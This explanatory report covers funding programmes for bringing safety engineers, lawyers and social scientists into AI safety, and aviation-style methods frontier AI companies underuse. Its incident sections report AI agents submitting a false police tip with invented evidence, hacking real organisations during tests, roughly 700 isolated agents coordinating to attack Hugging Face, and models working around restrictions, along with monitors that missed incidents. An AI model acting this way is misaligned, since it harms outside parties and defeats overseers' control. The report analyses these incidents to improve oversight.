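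Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This could help applicants from unfamiliar disciplines, since they have few people to persuade. But a grantmaker short of time will probably find it easier to judge applicants whose work the grantmaker's colleagues already know. The organisation is also looking for people to found new projects, especially among staff at frontier AI companies. Lawyers have had a clearer route to funding through a call for AI governance proposals that closed in January 2026. According to *Request for Proposals*, the call covered law and policy and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year.

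In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, launched *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a $20 million programme to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Applicants had to say what safety meant for their whole system, under what conditions it would hold, and how they would prove it. A safety engineer would recognise these requirements. NSF also listed "reliability under human error" among the acceptable subjects, but it ran the programme from its computing directorate. It later announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, mostly on robots, vehicles and learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees. One team planned to search for rare but realistic situations that make self-driving software fail. None of NSF's project summaries mentions human error.

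Britain's AI institute, AISI, ran two programmes. The first was for "systemic" safety, which means protecting hospitals, power grids and other parts of society from the risks of the AI they adopt. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* cited Dobbe and invited people from engineering safety science and from research on AI's social effects. It ruled out work on the models themselves, such as making their answers more accurate, but allowed a project to help people trust genuine news when AI answers are unreliable.

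AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that more than 300 teams applied and 20 won grants of up to £200,000. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. The science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI at high-hazard sites. Other winners are examining how automation affects operators' skills, which Bainbridge wrote about in 1983.

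The second programme, the Alignment Project, was for research on making models do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and funded 60 of more than 800 applicants. Its grants went up to £1 million, five times the limit for systemic safety grants. To attract newcomers, the institute arranged its research questions by discipline. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes cryptography, complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying with colleagues how incentives, and what an AI system remembers or forgets, could shape its behaviour.

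Safety engineers had their own funder in Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering safety. It paid about £10 million of the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, and York paid the rest, according to the *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018). From 2018 to 2023 the programme funded 26 demonstration projects, published 169 papers and trained over 1,000 people, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The projects were in fields such as shipping, space and healthcare. The work continues at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, directed by John McDermid, one of the engineers behind the sepsis study.

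| Programme | Who could apply | What it invited | What it excluded or did not name |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | American universities and non-profits | Safety guarantees for whole systems | Defence against adversaries |
| AISI, systemic safety | Teams led from Britain | Safety science, social research, law | Work on the models themselves |
| AISI, Alignment Project | Researchers worldwide | Mathematics, computing, economics, cognitive science | Safety engineering and law |
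| York programme | Partners in several industries | Safety engineering for robots and autonomous systems | Frontier AI models |

None of these four programmes was intended to pay safety engineers to work on the most capable models. AISI invited safety engineers to study the places that use AI, and mathematicians and economists to study the AI itself.

The British money was also short-lived, and a university can't easily build a research group on a grant that lasts a year. Twenty grants of £200,000 come to £4 million at most, less than half the sum announced in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) told applicants that larger grants would follow in a second phase. AISI's *Grants* page mentions no second phase, only a new fund for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse. The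 Alignment Project may not be repeated either, since AISI's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

### Bringing in people from other fields

Fellowships offer another way into AI safety. The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship has run since 2022. It pairs researchers from other fields, who usually have a doctorate or are working towards one, with mentors in AI safety for about three months. The call for its first winter programme, which began in November 2026, listed fields including mathematics, neuroscience, ecology, political theory, linguistics and the humanities. It also listed engineering in general, but not safety engineering, human factors or law.

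The 2024 PIBBSS fellowship shows that a programme can recruit people from other fields without importing their methods. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research but studied sparse autoencoders, tools for finding recognisable features inside a neural network. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematics professor at Toronto, worked on the statistical theory of learning. At least five of the 12 projects that PIBBSS lists were about the mathematics or inner workings of neural networks. Aron Vallinder came closer to importing a method, using ideas from cultural evolution to study how language models come to cooperate. The organisers wanted a better balance of research directions the next year.

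PIBBSS counts over 73 alumni of its fellowship and names Anthropic, AISI, Google, Oxford and Harvard among the places they went, but it gives no breakdown by employer or discipline.

Anthropic runs a larger fellowship, which has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Mentors propose the projects and fellows choose among them, so most newcomers probably start from questions the company is already asking. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic full time. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate or experience in machine learning, and says successful fellows have come from fields such as physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and "other quantitative backgrounds". Security is the only one of the five outside disciplines it names.

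### What the job advertisements show

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) has the best available count of jobs. It covers three years of advertisements from the AI safety and security section of the 80,000 Hours job board. Of 645 advertisements from six AI companies, 48.7% had a tag for information security, 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. (An advertisement can have several tags.) Across all 540 organisations, only 44 advertisements (1.2%) had a legal tag.

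The board lists only jobs that its staff think could do a lot of good, which evidently include security jobs, so these figures don't mean that half of an AI company's jobs are in security. The board has no tags for safety engineering, human factors or social science, so Zurek could not count those jobs.

Across all kinds of work, however, Anthropic and OpenAI advertised more jobs in sales than in research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's in March 2026, while research made up 12% and 7%. A legal job at an AI company is not necessarily a safety job, and three of Anthropic's openings were for lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts. Safety job titles can also mislead. According to a personal newsletter, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles,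 And a Glimpse of the Future*, OpenAI's advertised safety jobs were in traditional security, while Anthropic wanted machine learning engineers for its Safeguards team.

Job advertisements also don't show how many people were hired. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. No public count shows how many safety engineers, human factors specialists or social scientists work at frontier AI companies, and even the total number of safety staff is a guess. A rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. AISI reports recruiting more than 100 technical staff but gives no breakdown by discipline.

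### Consultants, advisers and decision-makers

Suppose a hazard analyst discovers that the coding agent on a company's live servers can delete the backups. A consultant would report this and move on to another client. An adviser on the staff could raise it again if nobody acted. Only an analyst with the authority to make decisions could make sure the customers' data was safe, by keeping the agent off the servers until someone moved the backups.

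Most safety engineers who have worked on frontier AI have done so from outside the companies that build it. The main exception is Khlaaf, who analysed Codex while at OpenAI and now works at the AI Now Institute, where she criticises the companies. Mylius applied STPA during a fellowship at a research centre. The engineers who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company and could not tell whether the safety case had affected a release.

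Security staff have a stronger position because a company would need them even if it had no interest in AI safety. Business customers ask how it protects their data, privacy law penalizes careless handling of personal information, and a thief who copied the model's weights would have the company's main product. Even so, many security jobs carry little authority. Zurek found that only 6% of 349 advertisements for leadership jobs across the field were tagged as information security, compared with 33.8% for policy. Companies may promote security chiefs from within or recruit them privately, so security's true share of leadership jobs could be higher.

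Lawyers can have power at an AI company, though not necessarily over safety. At OpenAI, they were among the staff who reviewed research before publication, and a former employee told Transformer that this review affected which projects people were willing to start. Researchers saw little point in spending months on work that the company might not let them publish. A legal department can therefore discourage safety research by doing its ordinary job of protecting the company.

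Social scientists seem mostly to advise. Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts shows that evidence about people can change a product, but there is no public sign that a social scientist at any frontier company can stop or delay a product's release.

### Whether the money came first

York is the clearest case of funding that led to little uptake. Its engineers had years of funding to work out how to argue that a machine-learning system is safe, yet AI companies took up safety cases only after people within AI safety had written about them. The funding did mean that York had experts ready to point out what the new safety cases lacked. York is also an imperfect test, because the foundation was paying for safer ships and hospitals and never promised to change how companies train chatbots.

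NSF's programme counts against funding as the explanation. It allowed projects on human error, but the first projects announced included none on that subject. It excluded defence against adversaries, but security became the most successful of the five disciplines in AI safety. Companies paid for much of the security work themselves, and some grants followed. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund issued calls on cybersecurity, biosecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. For security, at least, philanthropic money seems to have supplemented the work rather than started it.

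Hiring people from a discipline doesn't guarantee that AI safety researchers will adopt its methods either. OpenAI advertised for social scientists in 2019, but researchers later replaced many of the human judges with models. Hiring one specialist may achieve little if nobody plans to use the results, and a team can stop using the specialist's methods once the specialist leaves.

Money matters more when the research itself is expensive. Many of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed found studies of people expensive, and a small grant could make such a study possible. But a safety engineer who wants to analyse a frontier company's agents needs the company's cooperation as well as money.

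The outside disciplines also have willing applicants. AISI turned down more than 280 proposals for systemic safety, though some were presumably weak and many came from computer scientists. Nobody seems to have tried a large programme that places safety engineers or human factors specialists inside frontier AI companies. The $10 million for Tsimerman's institute would pay 25 of them $200,000 a year each for two years. If companies gave them access and still ignored their methods, lack of money would no longer be a plausible excuse.

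## Useful methods that were left unused

Safety specialists working at frontier AI companies would have many methods to try. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used accident investigation, numerical limits on risk, staffing rules and the power to stop unsafe work. AI companies have used these methods only a little, or only in part.

### Learning from crashes and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

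Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, so pilots have a good reason to admit mistakes.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, so it has no past approvals to defend. It can demand documents and gets technical help from the manufacturer's engineers, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Its investigators try to find out why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

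Flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better engines and navigation, so it's hard to say how much investigations contributed. But engineers did learn from them where to look for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the faults behind modern aircraft accidents lay in the safety requirements or in earlier work such as hazard analysis, and that no accident came from a failure to check a system against its requirements. Without investigations, the industry might have kept putting most of its effort into checking code.

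### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described Claude models taking unwanted actions on real websites. One model exploited a flaw to run commands on a university's server, and another invented evidence about a murder.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a tip through the page's form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description.

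An accident investigator would list the safeguards and ask why each had seemed good enough.

| Safeguard | Why it probably seemed adequate | Why it didn't prevent or reveal the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | They forbade logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and anything destructive | They didn't forbid submitting a form |
| A classifier that blocks escapes from test environments | It looks for models that probe their surroundings or unexpectedly get internet access | Anthropic announced it six weeks after the tip, and this model was supposed to be online |
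| A search of 481 million transcripts | It covered far more than the tests already known to have gone wrong | It looked for serious incidents, and Anthropic reported the results almost three weeks before it found the tip |
| The police website's spam filter | It keeps junk away from detectives | It caught the tip, so no detective saw it and complained |

The classifier comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the search from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Both followed Anthropic's discovery that Claude models had hacked real organisations during tests meant to be offline. The company had strengthened its defences against the accident it already knew about. An investigator would ask whether the search included the July 18 run and, if so, whether the reviewing model read the tip and rated it too minor to report.

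Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and about nine more to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic attributed the last few days to its technical review. The model had completed its task without an error message, and the spam filter that prevented harm also removed the most likely source of a complaint.

The tip doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation for most of the behaviours in its report, which is "persistence", or Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Anthropic, Claude was apparently just producing example content, so training it to respect restrictions might not have helped, but blocking form submissions would have. Anthropic has since built tools that block every case it described, and it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring.

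Anthropic did have something like a flight recorder in its own test logs, where it found the tip. Such logs record what the model did, but an investigator would also need to know who approved the use of live websites and what risks they considered. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI with past industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They point out that software teams automatically keep every version of their code but record the decisions behind it haphazardly, if at all.

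### Investigators by invitation

AI recently had something close to an outside accident inquiry. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to communicate and coordinate.

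OpenAI also published its own report. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's report showed little self-reflection about decision-making or safety culture, and found METR's account far more revealing. But METR's account was mainly about the agents, whereas an aviation inquiry would give as much attention to the managers.

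The prospect of outside scrutiny can be useful in itself. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting files to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would get access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expect different terms in future. The new access is progress, though it still depends on Anthropic's permission.

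Near-miss reporting depends even more on goodwill. METR (2026) published two of its own security near misses, including an attacker's failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that models had made use of badly configured test environments without harming any outside system. According to a report that Bot Mutiny summarises, Google said nothing about a May test in which Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

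Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect cases that are already known, mostly through the press. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but its definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a false tip in a spam folder would probably not qualify. The White House went further in October, when a new federal task force demanded immediate disclosure of unauthorised behaviour by agents and cooperation with law enforcement, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026).

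That demand resembles aviation's compulsory reporting of accidents, but without the protected channel for near misses. An engineer who expects the police to get involved may avoid examining the logs closely. Protection would be harder to arrange in AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a detailed report from one of a handful of frontier companies would reveal its source. Legal immunity would have to provide much of the protection that anonymity provides in aviation.

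### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Engineers of critical systems investigate failures after they happen, but they also decide beforehand how often a failure may occur. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the worst failures of an aircraft system, whose probability must be below one in a billion per hour. They add that engineers must say how confident they are in that figure. Someone who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in 20.

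Suppose a company runs *n* independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure in each test is *p*, the probability of a completely clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

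*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on a failure rate when tests have found no failures. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or one failure in 3,333 uses. If people use an AI model a million times a day, that record is still consistent with 300 failures a day.

To support a claim of one failure in a billion, the company would need to run three billion tests without a failure. One failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 4.7 billion. For an aircraft, where the limit is on failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 planes would have to fly continuously for more than 340 years to reach three billion hours.

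An AI company could conceivably run three billion automated tests, but the calculation would still assume that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the grader notices every failure. Nobody can check those assumptions to that precision. For example, Anthropic's searches found four hacking incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but all four came from evaluations built by one partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced the internet connection behind the first three to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Millions of transcripts from properly sealed tests provide almost no evidence about the risk in an unsealed one. The first search also missed an incident, which is a serious problem for a claim that allows one failure in a billion.

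Testing a model from the outside gives "very low confidence", according to Bloomfield and Rushby, who say that critical systems need different methods and not just more effort. Aviation engineers get around this problem by using what they know about how a system works. They add backup components and simple "guards" that check a complicated component's actions. A guard that refuses every command from an AI model to delete data backups can be small enough for engineers to verify completely, even if nobody understands the model.

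Somebody also has to choose the limit. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear power led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable. The level of risk considered tolerable varies, since people seem to accept deaths in cars more readily than deaths in planes or trains. AI companies mostly describe catastrophic risk in words such as "low". Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme that seeks quantitative guarantees for AI systems, comes closest to aviation's approach. Bloomfield and Rushby think it covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system.

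The best argument against numerical limits is that a made-up figure for a risk like losing control of AI could look more scientific than it is. That objection doesn't apply to common failures that a company can count, such as coding agents deleting files they were told to keep.

### How much one supervisor can watch

Many guards eventually refer a decision to a person, who may be tired. American nuclear regulations generally limit control room operators to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 hours in any seven days. A long-standing British rule gives air traffic controllers a half-hour break after at most two hours at a position. There is very strong evidence that tiredness harms attention, but weaker evidence for any particular limit. Mackworth's experiments suggest that two hours may be too long to watch a screen where almost nothing happens.

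A similar standard for AI would start with the amount of work. Suppose 12 coding agents each refer five decisions an hour to a person, and a proper review takes two minutes. That makes 120 minutes of reviewing every hour. If a reviewer should be busy no more than 70% of the time, or 42 minutes an hour, the company needs three reviewers on duty (120/42 is about 2.9) and others to relieve them. The standard would also need a minimum workload, because people with almost nothing to review stop paying attention.

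Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, suggests using AI to back up tired people. In his example from laboratory safety, a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) get past both. A tired person on a night shift notices only 50%, so 15% get past both. Radpour presents this as a success for the AI, because the tired person alone would have missed half, but the pair still misses two and a half times as many hazards as when the person is rested. In practice they could miss more, since people and models tend to miss some of the same things, as Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment found.

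No frontier AI company appears to have published limits on the workload of its human supervisors. Anthropic's escape classifier alerts a person when it blocks something, but the usefulness of an alert depends on how many others that person has already handled that day.

Staffing rules fit AI badly, partly because there is so much to review. In Anthropic's larger search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which the company had Claude review. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for 77 reviewers. Also, most people who supervise agents are customers at their own desks, and no one can put them on a roster. A standard could realistically cover a company's own safety staff and the few cases that automated review leaves to them.

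### When a warning becomes normal

Even when a rested supervisor raises the alarm, managers may explain it away. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights. Because those shuttles had landed safely, NASA and its contractor came to treat the damage as acceptable, and then judged later damage by the new standard. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but managers went ahead.

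Researchers who use Vaughan's method read old memos and interview staff to reconstruct how each step looked reasonable when people took it. Kroll and colleagues find a similar pattern at Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. These cases are persuasive, but researchers choose them because they ended badly. Companies also accept many oddities that never cause trouble, and researchers rarely study those.

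The practical remedy is to give someone the authority to stop work. Kroll and colleagues cite the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which sets strict requirements for submarine hulls. They write that the *Scorpion* is the only submarine covered by the programme to have been lost, and that the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to get it back to sea. The cause of the loss is still disputed, which weakens the example. They also warn against appointing an official critic for show. In experiments, a devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows the dissent is only a role. A useful critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision.

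Kroll and colleagues claim that AI developers have not learned the lessons of past disasters, such as the dangers of constantly rushing and of punishing people who bring bad news. Their evidence on frontier companies is thin. Their most detailed AI examples are a biased healthcare model from a 2019 study and the 2018 Uber crash. They also list problems in a table, such as safety reviews that lack veto power, but don't tie them to any frontier company.

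Large technology companies also supply a good counterexample, because they have accepted a stopping rule for outages, which cost them money directly. They practise "site reliability engineering", which gives each online service an error budget. If a service must work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, its engineers can delay new features. Executives can overrule them, but the culture discourages this and requires a written review afterwards.

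Events in 2026 give mixed evidence for the claim that AI companies have left these lessons unlearned. Anthropic published embarrassing findings and stopped its evaluations from using the live internet, which is evidence against a culture that suppresses bad news. But its agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, some in May and others in August, according to Cross. If staff knew about the May forms and let the work continue, that would look like normalization. If nobody knew, Anthropic had a detection problem, as with the police tip. The claim is best supported on veto power, because Carlucci and colleagues found a gap in company documents over who can withdraw a model's approval. "Unlearned" is too strong for the other lessons, which companies seem to learn unevenly and often after an accident.

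Deviance is also harder to define in AI. NASA's engineers could compare the temperature on a cold morning with those at earlier launches, but language models do odd things every day, and work could never resume if an officer stopped it for each one. A company would have to write down in advance what would trigger a stop, such as any unapproved action on an outside website, and accept that a rival might carry on in the meantime.

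### Which to try first

The ranking below is a judgment about frontier AI companies, with 1 for the most valuable method and for the cheapest trial.

| Method | Likely value | Cost of a first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigation and protected near-miss reports | 1 | 2 |
| Power to stop work, with studies of how the company decides | 2 | 4 |
| Workload and staffing standards | 3 | 1 |
| Numerical limits on risk | 4 | 3 |

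Investigating incidents is the most valuable of these unused methods because incidents are already happening, several have causes that other companies could share, and lessons about test environments still apply to later models. A trial could use the investigators who already visit these companies, with a promise that nobody can veto their findings. The trial would take staff time and cause some embarrassment.

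The power to stop work could prevent more harm than an investigation after an incident, but only if executives respect it when a release is at stake. Because it can delay releases, it is also the most expensive of the unused methods to try. A company could start with the agents it uses internally, where a day's pause would delay its own engineers but not its customers.

Staffing standards affect fewer decisions, but a company could test one within a month. It could plant harmless alerts among the real ones, vary the length of shifts, and count how many of the planted alerts staff catch at each shift length.

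Numerical limits come last because they work poorly for the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers most, and setting them properly requires a public decision about tolerable risk. Even a trial of one countable type of failure would need a great many realistic tests. The rule of three requires no extra tests, however, and any company that reports no failures in *n* tests could print 3/*n*, the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate, beside that result.
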